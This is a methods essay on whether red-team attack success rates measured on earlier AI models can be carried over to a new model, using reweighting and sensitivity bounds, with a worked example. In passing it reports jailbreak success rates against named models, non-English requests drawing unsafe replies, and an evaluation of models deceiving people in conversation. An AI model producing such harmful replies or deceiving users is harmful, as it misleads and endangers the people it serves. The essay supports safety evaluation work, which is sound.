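# How far past red-team results carry over to new AI models: bounds from sensitivity analysis and observed covariates

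## Why an old red-team result may not hold for a new model

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find where its safeguards fail. People or automated AI models send it requests meant to draw out harmful output, and testers count how often this works. The failure rate is the share of attempts or conversations in which the model produces the harmful behavior that testers are tracking. When the attempts are attacks, it is usually called the attack success rate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 902 harmful replies in 15,652 automated attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, an attack success rate of 5.76%.

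Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety tests before a release, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. But each test measures one model, and the decision often concerns the next one. For example, a developer may have red-team results on several earlier models and be weeks from releasing a new one, when a safety team, customer or insurer asks how high the new model's failure rate could be. The earlier results are the source data, and the new model, in the use the asker has in mind, is the target.

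Under European rules, too, someone has to judge when an old assessment still counts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Its text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets developers avoid repeating the parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also calls for outside evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot find any after reasonable efforts.

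Car safety has an established way to apply one car's crash-test results to another. When the European crash-test program Euro NCAP gave the Skoda Superb five stars in August 2025, it relied on results for the closely related Volkswagen Passat, as Cleary (2025) reported for CarsGuide. For a result to carry over to a variant within the same model range, Euro NCAP's *Technical Bulletin* requires a weight within 150 kg of the tested car, the same or almost the same front structure, the same number of side doors, and safety equipment at least as good. The list works because engineers know what decides the outcome of a crash. Language models have no comparable list, and two releases can share a developer and most of a name but still differ in something that affects how they respond to attacks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that "the model" a developer tests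 and "the model" a customer uses may be different things.

The old rate is sometimes a decent guess. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 by having that model continue conversations that people had held with an earlier model, and compared this forecast with the naive guess that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecast was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between the two models, and the forecast was closer for eight of those. Assuming no change is therefore often harmless, but the old rates alone don't show where that assumption will fail.

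### What can change between one test and the next

According to Kaur, a failure rate depends on the model, the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat model (the harms and attackers that the test assumes) and the sampling. A tester who changes any of the last four gets a different rate from the same model. When applying an old result to a new model, it helps to group these factors into the mix of requests and attackers, the model itself, and the way of counting failures.

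Language is one way the mix of requests can change. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights are public. In English, none of the 75 replies was unsafe. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe replies out of 375, or 9.3%. If a team tested only in English and then launched in Kenya, the zero rate would not hold there. The pooled gap is more reliable than the figures for single languages, which are shaky because a machine translated the requests and another model labeled the replies. The mix can also change while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between neighboring deployments, although OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during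 that time.

A red-team result can change even when only the model changes. Franco ran the attacks behind the 5.76% rate for Opus 4.8 against a second Anthropic model, Fable 5, with the same requests, attacker and judges, and the rate was 2.72%. Nothing in the Opus result indicated that the rate would fall by about half. General guidance on AI research makes the same point. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to take a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) treats generalizing from a small model to a large one, or from one model family to another, as an assumption.

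Measured failure rates also depend on how failures are counted. Franco had five AI models judge each apparently successful attack. For the same replies from Fable 5, the failure rate is 4.45% if one vote is enough to call a reply harmful and 0.82% if all five judges must agree. The definition of failure also affects the rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scored one set of outputs under three nested definitions: harmful replies only, then harmful replies plus any failure to refuse, then both of these plus gibberish. One of its models, GPT-OSS, wrote gibberish 6.10% of the time, which counts as failure only under the broadest definition. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, argues for standardizing the whole testing process partly because the effects of evaluation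 choices can be mistaken for differences in robustness.

A change in counting is also the easiest of these changes to correct. If the testers kept their transcripts, they can score the old replies again under the new rule. Franco kept every judge's verdict, so switching to another voting rule requires no new judging. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) addresses the broader question of when two attack success rates are comparable.

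More testing of the old models will not resolve the remaining uncertainty. Kaur lists three requirements for any inference from a test to real use: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the real ones, and grounds for thinking that a pass reflects a general property of the model and not familiarity with the test. Extra attempts only increase the sample size. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a similar question about whether a method for steering behavior that works on one model, with one set of prompts, will also work on other models and in real use.

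### Confounding and hidden factors

Suppose patients die more often at a town's university hospital than at its small clinic. The hospital may still give better care, because ambulances take the worst cases there. How sick patients are on arrival affects both where they go and whether they survive, which distorts the comparison. Statisticians call this distortion confounding, and the severity of the illness a confounder. If both places record severity, an analyst can compare patients who were equally sick. If neither does, severity is an unmeasured confounder, and reanalyzing the existing records can't remove its influence.

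Comparisons between AI models can also be confounded. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that, in usage logs, whatever leads a person to choose a particular model can also affect how that person's conversation is scored. Red-team data have a similar problem. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with the same requests and judges but a newer attacking model, and the attack success rate rose to 8.19%. Either a weaker target or a stronger attacker would raise the rate. Franco argues that the attacker cannot explain everything, since Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 in one category of harm, which a stronger attacker should not cause. Franco cautiously concludes that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco had not done so.

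Franco reported the swap, but unrecorded differences are harder to deal with. The people attacking the new model may be more practiced than the old testers, or the developer may have changed a stage of training without announcing it. A hidden factor is anything unrecorded that both affects failures and is distributed differently in the source and the target. Variation in attackers' skill does not distort the comparison if skill is distributed the same way in both. Nor does a difference that has no effect on failures. Analysts can adjust for observed covariates, which are recorded features of an attempt or a model, such as the task family or the model's scale.

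Adjusting for recorded features can miss the true effect. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared adjustment methods with a real experiment on a new software feature. For one of the two outcomes studied, none of these methods recovered the experimental result. The study attributes this to an unobserved confounder.

### What sensitivity analysis does

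Sensitivity analysis calculates how large the hidden factor, if it exists, would have to be to change the conclusion. It does not estimate or remove the factor, so people still have to judge whether one that large is plausible.

In the classic case, some scientists suggested in the 1950s that a hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had roughly nine times the risk of non-smokers. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that, to account for the whole difference, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could name one that was. This result, known as Cornfield's inequality, is still used alongside newer measures such as the E-value. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang and Zhang, 2026) describes the purpose of both as assessing how well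 an observed association stands up to unmeasured confounding.

*The Language of Approval* (2025) studied which features of writing win positive feedback online, and simulated hidden factors of increasing strength to see when its results would vanish. To eliminate most of the effects, a hidden factor would have to explain more than 13% of the variation left over after accounting for everything else. The strongest measured factor explained 12%, so a hidden factor only slightly stronger could overturn the finding. How much confidence the finding deserves therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers had looked for the important factors.

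The marginal sensitivity model limits how far the new model's cases (the target) may differ from the old red-team cases (the source) in unrecorded ways. The analyst first reweights the old results to match the target's mix of observed covariates, for example by giving coding tasks more weight if the new model will do more coding. The analyst then assumes that hidden factors make any kind of case at most Γ (gamma) times more or less common in the target than those covariates imply. A Γ of 1 means nothing hidden has changed, while a Γ of 2 means any kind of case may be up to twice as common or as little as half as common. The analyst then computes the highest failure rate that the chosen Γ allows. Γ also covers changes in the model itself, because attempts that end in failure are more common with a weaker model. The breaking point is the Γ at which this worst-case rate reaches the highest acceptable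 failure rate.

In a study of a medical treatment, a hidden factor can mislead only if it is related to both who received the treatment and how patients fared. The robustness value, which Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced in 2019, is the share of the variation in each that the factor must explain to change the conclusion. With red-team data, the two variables are whether a case belongs to the source or the target and whether the model fails. A low value means that a weak hidden factor could change the conclusion. Observed covariates such as task family and model scale also explain shares of variation, so an analyst can compare their strength with the robustness value, which is called benchmarking, and judge whether an unrecorded factor is likely to be stronger than they are.

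### From treatments to new models

Both tools were built for analyzing causal effects in observational studies, where nobody assigned the treatment at random. Red-team records contain no treatment, and the goal is to estimate a rate, but methods for carrying trial results over to a new population connect the two settings. For example, a drug trial may have enrolled mostly younger people, while the doctors reading it treat older ones. Statisticians reweight the trial's participants to resemble the doctors' patients, then ask what unrecorded difference between the groups could overturn the result. In red-teaming, attempts on earlier models correspond to the participants, and the new model's expected use corresponds to the patients. The tools can then be applied with membership in the target population as the variable that takes the place of treatment.

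The formal theory of transportability, as Reynolds summarizes it, establishes when a causal relation found in a source can be worked out for a target, given a diagram of how the two differ. The theory does not supply that diagram, so its users have to assume one. *From More to Better* (2026), on experiments in the age of AI, argues that such assumptions must be stated and scrutinized, and that even millions of data points are credible only under assumptions that link them to the question. For red-team results, the assumption that most needs scrutiny is that nothing important went unrecorded. Sensitivity analysis quantifies how badly that assumption may fail.

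Seven searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026, run on 6 December 2026, found no study that applies the whole method to red-team results across model generations. The closest in technique is *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026), which extends the line of work that includes the robustness value. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1's results on a set of competition mathematics problems to estimate how it would do on altered versions. Adjusting for observed differences gave too high an estimate, most of all when the alterations changed a problem's logic and not just its numbers. As they allowed for stronger hidden factors, the worst-case estimate fell until it matched the true performance. They could identify the strength at which this happened because they had the answers for the altered problems. When those answers are unavailable,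 they propose judging the likely strength from observed features. Their study tests one model on new problems, with no attackers and no successor model.

In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) study panels of consumers simulated by language models. Reweighting can correct a panel that represents the wrong customers, but not one that gives wrong answers for the right customers. For the second problem, they propose a bound, also written Γ, on the gap between the average answers of simulated and real consumers who share the same recorded traits. In their example, a promotion is predicted to raise purchases by three percentage points, but the gap could plausibly be as large as five points, so in the worst case purchases fall by two points. Their Γ is a number of points added or subtracted, whereas the Γ of the marginal sensitivity model multiplies how common a kind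 of case is, so the values are not interchangeable.

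## Setting up the comparison and adjusting for what was recorded

Sensitivity analysis starts from the adjusted rate, which accounts for every recorded difference between the old tests and the new use. To calculate it, an analyst defines the rate to be estimated for the new model, makes the old counts comparable with that rate, lists the recorded features of the attempts and the models, and reweights the old results to match the new use.

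An invented example shows what each step does. A developer has run 10,000 attacks on four earlier models. Each model's attacks were split evenly between task family A, where 2% succeeded overall, and task family B, where 0.2% did. Two of the models are large variants, which took 3,000 attacks each, and two are small variants, which took 2,000 each. Attacks succeeded at the same overall rate on the large variants as on the small ones. The new model will also come in a large and a small variant. The developer expects 10% of attacks on it to belong to family A and 90% to family B, with 70% of each family aimed at the large variant. It will accept an attack success rate of up to 1%. Of the old attacks, 110 succeeded, a raw rate of 1.10%, which would put the new model just above the developer's limit.

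### Defining the target rate

Testers often compute an attack success rate without saying what it estimates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft distinguish the rate that testers observe from the probability of success they want to estimate. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and what resources and information the attackers have. The developer in the example would have to state which replies count as harmful, that one goal in ten falls in family A, and that each attacker gets one try.

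In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for benchmarks. As Executive Gov reported, they distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. A release decision requires an estimate for the broader population, because attackers won't keep to the requests on the testers' list.

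The OpenAI forecasts for GPT-5.4 had an unusually well-defined target. Williams and colleagues predicted the share of real conversations in which the released model would misbehave, as judged by automated graders whose instructions they fixed in advance. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic, which let them check the forecasts and learn from any errors.

The predicted number of failures also depends on whether the failure rate is per attack or per conversation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* predicts how many failures a deployment will produce by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. If the 1% limit applied to each attack, a million attacks at that limit would produce 10,000 failures. If it applied to conversations that each contained several attacks, the same million attacks would produce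 fewer.

### Making the counts comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing attack success rates requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing and that each rate measure its own probability accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, however many patients take part. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mistake in a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method of attacking Meta's Llama 2 and 31% for a rival method. The study's own method got 392 replies to each request and needed only the most promising one to be harmful, while the rival got one reply. If a request draws a harmful reply 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 98%.

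According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), safety studies still differ in whether they count single requests, longer conversations or the best of several tries. An analyst can convert one kind of count into another if the testers logged every try. If they logged only the final result, the old rate may be unusable for the new target.

Judges also make mistakes, and these affect the measured rate in a predictable way. Let p be the true failure rate. Then

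measured rate = (share of harmful replies the judge catches) × p + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. When failures are rare, false alarms affect the measured rate most. Suppose the new model's true failure rate is 0.38% and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, the measured rate is 0.84%. If it wrongly flags 1%, the measured rate is 1.34%, which is over the developer's limit even though the model's true rate is unchanged.

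Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, measured how much such choices change a rate. ASSERT is a Microsoft tool that ties each reported rate to a written specification of the choices behind it. They used it to test whether models deceive people in conversation, with another model playing the user, and collected 120 conversations per model. They report the share of conversations that complied with the rules. The table gives the failure rate, which is the share that did not comply.

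| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

Each row uses the same conversations and changes only the judge. GPT-5.5 has the lowest failure rate of the three models under one judge and the highest under another. Judges that agree on the number of failures can still disagree about which conversations failed. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 together flagged 36 of GPT-5.5's conversations, but only 10 were flagged by both. By comparison, GPT-5.5's failure rate ranged only from 13% to 18% when new conversations were generated from the same scenarios.

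The measured failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.5's failure rate was below 10% when Fogliato and colleagues told the GPT-5.5 judge to flag only unambiguous evidence, and about 20% when they told it to flag anything plausible. Their standard rule fails a conversation that breaks any one criterion, so a longer list of criteria gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. With ten independent criteria and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, 9.6% of flawless conversations would fail.

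An analyst has to settle all this before the sensitivity analysis, because no value of Γ can represent a change of judge. Γ limits how much more or less common a kind of case may be in the target, while a new judge changes which cases count as failures. The best remedy is to have the new judge score the old transcripts. Without transcripts, the analyst can check each judge against human labels on a fresh batch of replies and solve the equation above for p. A judge's error rates may differ between models, so the check has to cover replies from each model concerned.

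### Listing the observed covariates

Some observed covariates, such as task family, language and whether the model could use tools, describe the attempt and can vary between attempts on the same model. Others, such as scale, release date and training method, describe the model and are the same for every attempt on it.

To adjust for a covariate, an analyst needs its mix in both the source and the target. *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations* (Nie, Imbens and Wager, 2021) uses the same kind of data for social programs, with outcomes from the city that ran a trial but only recorded traits, such as age and marital status, from the city where the results would be applied. For a new AI model, the analyst has only an expected mix of attempts.

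That expected mix usually has to come from logs of the previous model's use. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. Ordinary logs are probably a weaker guide to what attackers will do, because attackers are a small minority of users and may change their habits when a new model appears. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that open-ended red-teaming changes its mix as testers find new attacks. The analyst should therefore compute the source mix from the attempts that testers actually made, not from the test plan.

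A label such as "family A" helps only if it means the same thing in both places. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a test set may contain the equivalent of beginner's questions on one kind of harm and graduate-level questions on another. They also read ten requests that one study had filed under forbidden political activity, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. If the old family A was mostly borderline requests and real attackers will send clear violations, a rate measured on the old requests does not apply to the attackers' requests.

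### Reweighting to the target's mix

The weight of each kind of case is its share of the target divided by its share of the source. Family A makes up 10% of the target and 50% of the source, so its weight is 0.2, and every attack in it counts as a fifth of an attack. Family B's weight is 90% divided by 50%, or 1.8. Combining family with scale gives four kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Source share | Target share | Weight | Failure rate |
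|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large variant | 30% | 7% | 0.23 | 2% |
| A, small variant | 20% | 3% | 0.15 | 2% |
| B, large variant | 30% | 63% | 2.10 | 0.2% |
| B, small variant | 20% | 27% | 1.35 | 0.2% |

The adjusted rate is the sum of each target share times the corresponding failure rate:

10% × 2% + 90% × 0.2% = 0.20% + 0.18% = 0.38%.

The two scales drop out of the sum because they have the same failure rates. Counting weighted failures gives the same answer. The 100 failures in family A count as 20 and the 10 in family B count as 18, for a total of 38 out of 10,000, or 0.38%. The new model now looks well within the 1% limit, entirely because the developer expects fewer attacks from the dangerous family. Nearly half of the adjusted rate comes from the ten failures in family B. If the attempts are independent, the rate's 95% confidence interval, accounting only for chance, is roughly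 0.26% to 0.50%.

With many covariates, a table like this soon has too few attempts in each row. An analyst can instead pool the source cases with a sample of target cases and fit a statistical model that predicts each case's group from its covariates. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* distinguishes two ways of turning that prediction into weights, and the 2016 paper recommends using the odds of belonging to the target when the target is separate from the source. With 10,000 cases from each group in the example, family A has 1,000 target cases and 5,000 source cases, which gives the correct weight of 0.2. The alternative weight, one divided by the probability of belonging to the source, suits a target that includes the source. Here it would give the failure rate for old and new attacks combined, 0.74%, which is almost double the right answer. Nie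 and colleagues estimate weights by balancing, choosing them so that the reweighted source matches the target's averages. In the example, the weights would have to bring family A to 10% and large variants to 70%.

The calculation assumes that cases with the same observed covariates fail equally often in the source and the target. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) gives the medical version of this assumption, which is that among people with the same recorded traits, joining the trial must be unrelated to how they would fare. For the developer, it means that the new model will fail in 2% of family A attacks and 0.2% of family B attacks, as the old ones did. Reweighting changes the mix of attacks but keeps each family's failure rate the same.

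Cases in the same family can differ in how dangerous they are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a model to reword harmful requests 25 ways and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If the new attackers favor more effective wordings than the old testers did, wording is a hidden factor that makes the adjusted rate too low.

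Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the mix of requests may not be the largest source of error. Williams and colleagues compared the error from using older conversations with the error from test conditions that did not match real use. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations where 35.2 occurred. They estimate that with perfectly realistic test conditions, the largest error on any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. Reweighting the old conversations would not have removed the mismatch in conditions.

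Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. The source can contain kinds of cases that the target lacks, because these get a weight of zero. But if the new model can browse the web and none of the old ones could, the source has no browsing cases to reweight, and the developer needs new tests.

The adjusted rate can be unreliable even when overlap technically holds. Suppose a kind of case makes up 20% of the target but only 20 of the 10,000 old attempts. Each of those 20 attempts gets a weight of 100, so a single failure among them would add one percentage point to the adjusted rate and use up the developer's whole allowance. Seeing no failures among them would still be weak evidence that the failure rate is low. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 attempts before a model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance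 of showing no failures.

### Why 10,000 attempts can still be only four models

The example has plenty of data on task families, because each model faced at least 1,000 attacks from each family. But it has only two large models and two small ones for comparing scale. If one of the large models happened to get unusually good safety training, that would affect the results of all 3,000 attacks on it, and of any further attacks on the same model.

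Economists face the same problem when they attach group-level facts to individual records and then treat the individuals as independent, which Moulton (1990) warned against in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe one of Moulton's cases, with 18,946 workers in 49 US states. After adjustment for the covariates, the remaining differences in earnings had a correlation of only 0.032 among workers in the same state. Yet the true standard error for a state-level covariate was 3.7 times the one that standard software reported.

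The formula behind that figure says that the variance of an estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + ρₓ × ρᵤ × (N − 1).

N is the average number of records per group, ρₓ is how alike the covariate's values are within a group, and ρᵤ is how alike the outcomes within a group remain after accounting for the covariates. In the example, each group is a model, with 2,500 attacks on average, and the covariate is scale, which never varies within a model, so ρₓ is 1. Suppose ρᵤ is 0.01, which at a failure rate of 1.1% means that individual models typically differ from the average by about one percentage point. The variance of the difference between large and small variants then grows about 26-fold, and its standard error grows about fivefold, from about 0.2 percentage points to about 1.1. The data show no difference, but this could easily happen even if one scale truly failed a percentage point more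 often than the other.

For this comparison, the 10,000 attacks provide about as much information as 385 independent ones. Running 100,000 attacks on the same four models would raise that number only to about 398, and it could not exceed 400 however many attacks were run. Testing a fifth and sixth model would help far more.

The problem mostly doesn't affect task family. Each model was tested equally on both families, so ρₓ is close to zero and the analyst can compare A with B within each model. But the gap between the families may differ between models, and the data contain only four such gaps.

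Standard corrections for grouped data don't work in this example because they need many groups. Cameron and Miller say that "few" groups can mean anything from under 20 to under 50, and developers rarely have that many comparable models. OpenAI's forecasting study had about 1.3 million conversations, but from only four deployments. The four models may not even be independent evidence. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that language models typically learn from similar data and that newer ones sometimes learn from synthetic text.

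Multilevel models fit such data better. They treat each AI model's failure rate as a draw from a distribution of rates, so a prediction for a new AI model accounts for differences between AI models as well as chance in individual attempts. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, built software for this at the UK AI Security Institute. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between AI models that weren't real. But the spread of failure rates across AI models still has to be estimated from the data. With four AI models, and assuming that their rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that spread runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

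## Bounding the failure rate with the marginal sensitivity model

The marginal sensitivity model allows the new model to fail more or less often than the old ones on cases with the same recorded features, as long as hidden differences stay within a factor of Γ. The adjusted rate of 0.38% then becomes a range that widens as Γ grows.

### From the odds of treatment to hidden types of attack

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed the model in 2006 for observational studies. It concerns the odds of treatment, which are the probability of receiving the treatment divided by the probability of not receiving it. An analyst can estimate these odds from recorded covariates such as age. Someone who could also see the hidden factors would sometimes arrive at different odds, and Tan's model assumes that the two differ by at most a factor of Γ:

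1/Γ ≤ (odds given covariates and hidden factors) ÷ (odds given covariates alone) ≤ Γ.

Suppose half of all 60-year-olds receive a drug, so their odds of receiving it are 1. If Γ is 2, hidden factors can move a particular 60-year-old's odds to anywhere between 0.5 and 2, or a probability between 33% and 67%. The model assumes nothing else about the hidden factors. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) points out that the analyst doesn't have to say how many there are.

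An older model by Paul Rosenbaum also uses a limit called Γ, but with a different meaning. Rosenbaum's model limits how far the odds can differ between two people with the same covariates, while Tan's limits how far each person's odds can differ from what the covariates alone would predict (Zhang and Zhao, 2022, *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*). Under Tan's model, one person's odds can be a factor of Γ above the prediction and another's a factor of Γ below it, so the odds of two people with the same covariates can differ by a factor of Γ². A value of Γ that seems reasonable in one model may therefore be too large or too small in the other.

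For red-team results, belonging to the target takes the place of receiving the treatment. Suppose an analyst pools 5,000 old attacks from family A with 1,000 attacks of the same family expected on the new model. The odds that an attack in this pool belongs to the target are 1,000 to 5,000, or 0.2. Experts made 10% of the old attacks and will make 20% of the new ones, but nobody recorded who the experts were. Among experts' attacks, the odds are 200 to 500, or 0.4. Knowing that an expert made the attack doubles the odds because experts' attacks are twice as common in the target as in the source.

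These two numbers always agree. For covariates x and a hidden type u, Bayes' rule gives

odds of target given x and u ÷ odds of target given x = share of u in the target ÷ share of u in the source,

where both shares are among cases with covariates x. The sizes of the two groups cancel. Tan's limit on the odds is therefore also a limit on how much more or less common any hidden type can be in the target. Nie and colleagues start from this second form when they carry the results of a job program from one place to another. Bertsimas, Imai and Li (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data*, describe the same limit as oversampling or undersampling the observed cases by a factor of at most Γ.

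Nie and colleagues also assume that cases with the same covariates and the same hidden type have the same outcomes in both places. A hidden type can include anything, and *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) adopts James Robins's suggestion to use the outcome itself. In red-teaming, the two hidden types are then attempts that end in failure and attempts that don't. The assumption then holds even when the new model behaves differently from the old one, so Γ can cover changes in the model itself.

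The other condition is overlap, which must also hold for hidden types. If attackers invent a method that no old tester tried, its share rises from zero, and no finite factor can bound that increase. The analyst can still assume that the new method raises each family's failure rate by at most a factor of Γ, but the old results contain no evidence about how large Γ should be.

### The bound for a yes/no outcome

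Let p be the source failure rate for one kind of case, such as family A attacks. Each hidden type contributes its share of the cases times its own failure rate, and no share can grow by more than a factor of Γ from source to target. The unknown failure rate in the target can therefore be at most Γp.

The attempts that don't fail set another limit. They make up 1 − p of the source and can shrink to no less than (1 − p)/Γ of the target, so failures can make up at most 1 − (1 − p)/Γ. Both limits hold, and the smaller one applies. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit:

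upper limit = the smaller of Γp and 1 − (1 − p)/Γ

lower limit = the larger of p/Γ and 1 − Γ(1 − p).

*Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) gives the same formulas for yes/no outcomes in treatment studies. It also shows that the limits are sharp, meaning that narrowing them would require more data or a stronger assumption. The upper limit can be reached with the outcome itself as the hidden factor.

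With p at 50% and Γ at 3, Γp would be an impossible 150%. The second formula gives an upper limit of 83%, and the lower limit is 17%. The two upper formulas agree when p equals 1/(Γ + 1), which is 25% for a Γ of 3. Below that point, the upper limit is Γp.

Most red-team failure rates are well below this threshold. For a rate like the 5.76% that Franco measured on Opus 4.8, multiplying by Γ gives the correct bound for every Γ up to about 16. So for rare failures, choosing Γ means deciding how many times higher the new model's failure rate could be than the adjusted rate. An analyst can use odds and hidden types to argue for a particular Γ, but the arithmetic stays as simple.

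### The breaking point

In the example, a Γ of 3 raises family A's failure rate from 2% to 6% and family B's from 0.2% to 0.6%. Weighted by the target's mix, the highest possible failure rate is

10% × 6% + 90% × 0.6% = 0.60% + 0.54% = 1.14%,

which is three times the adjusted rate and over the developer's 1% limit. Because Γ multiplies the whole adjusted rate, the upper limit reaches 1% at a breaking point of 1% ÷ 0.38%, or about 2.6.

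| Γ | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Highest rate with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.48% |
| 1.5 | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.72% |
| 2 | 0.19% | 0.76% | 0.96% |
| 2.5 | 0.15% | 0.95% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.14% | 1.44% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1.90% | 2.40% |

If the developer is confident that no hidden type will be more than twice as common in the target, the new model passes. If a factor of three is plausible, the developer can't tell from the old results whether it will pass, because at a Γ of 3 the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.13% to 1.14%.

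Basit, Latif and Wahed (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators of Causal Effects*, use the same idea to classify treatment studies. They call a study sensitive if a small hidden factor would overturn its conclusion, and insensitive if only a very large one would. They add that deciding what counts as large isn't easy, and point to methods that compare hidden factors with observed ones.

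The breaking point also depends on the forecast of the target's attack mix. If family A makes up 15% of attacks instead of 10%, the adjusted rate is 0.47% and the breaking point falls to 2.1. Γ limits only hidden changes within a family and treats the mix of families as known, so it does not cover this error. Nie and colleagues suggest allowing for badly estimated weights by multiplying Γ by a second factor, M. An M of 1.5 would cover the error here, since family A's weight is 1.5 times what the developer expected, but it would lower the breaking point to about 1.8 because it also allows family B's weight to rise by half. When the doubt is about one number, such as family A's share, recalculating the adjusted rate with a more pessimistic value is simpler and gives a tighter bound.

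### Adding sampling error

Γ says nothing about chance. The adjusted rate has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. Since the developer worries only about a rate that is too high, a one-sided 95% limit is appropriate:

0.38% + 1.645 × 0.06% = 0.48%.

Multiplying this limit by Γ gives the last column of the table. The breaking point falls from 2.6 to about 2.1 (1% ÷ 0.48%), so a Γ of 2 still passes narrowly.

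More attacks on the old models would bring this limit closer to 0.38%, so the breaking point could rise toward 2.6 but not beyond it. The 0.48% figure also doesn't account for the possibility that the four old models were an unusually safe group, so Γ has to be large enough to cover that too.

Sampling error matters most when the old tests found no failures. A small sample can miss failures that the source contains, so the true failure rate may be above zero even when the observed rate is zero. Using the observed rate as the true rate would give a bound of zero however large Γ is, because Γ multiplies that rate. The calculation would then imply that no hidden change could cause a failure.

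The remedy is to put an upper limit on the source rate first, then multiply that limit by Γ. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A thousand clean attempts give a limit of 0.30%, which a Γ of 3 raises to 0.90%. The 299 clean attempts that Kaur calculated are just enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, so their breaking point against a 1% threshold is 1, and any hidden change could push the bound above the threshold. A breaking point of 3 would require about 900 clean attempts.

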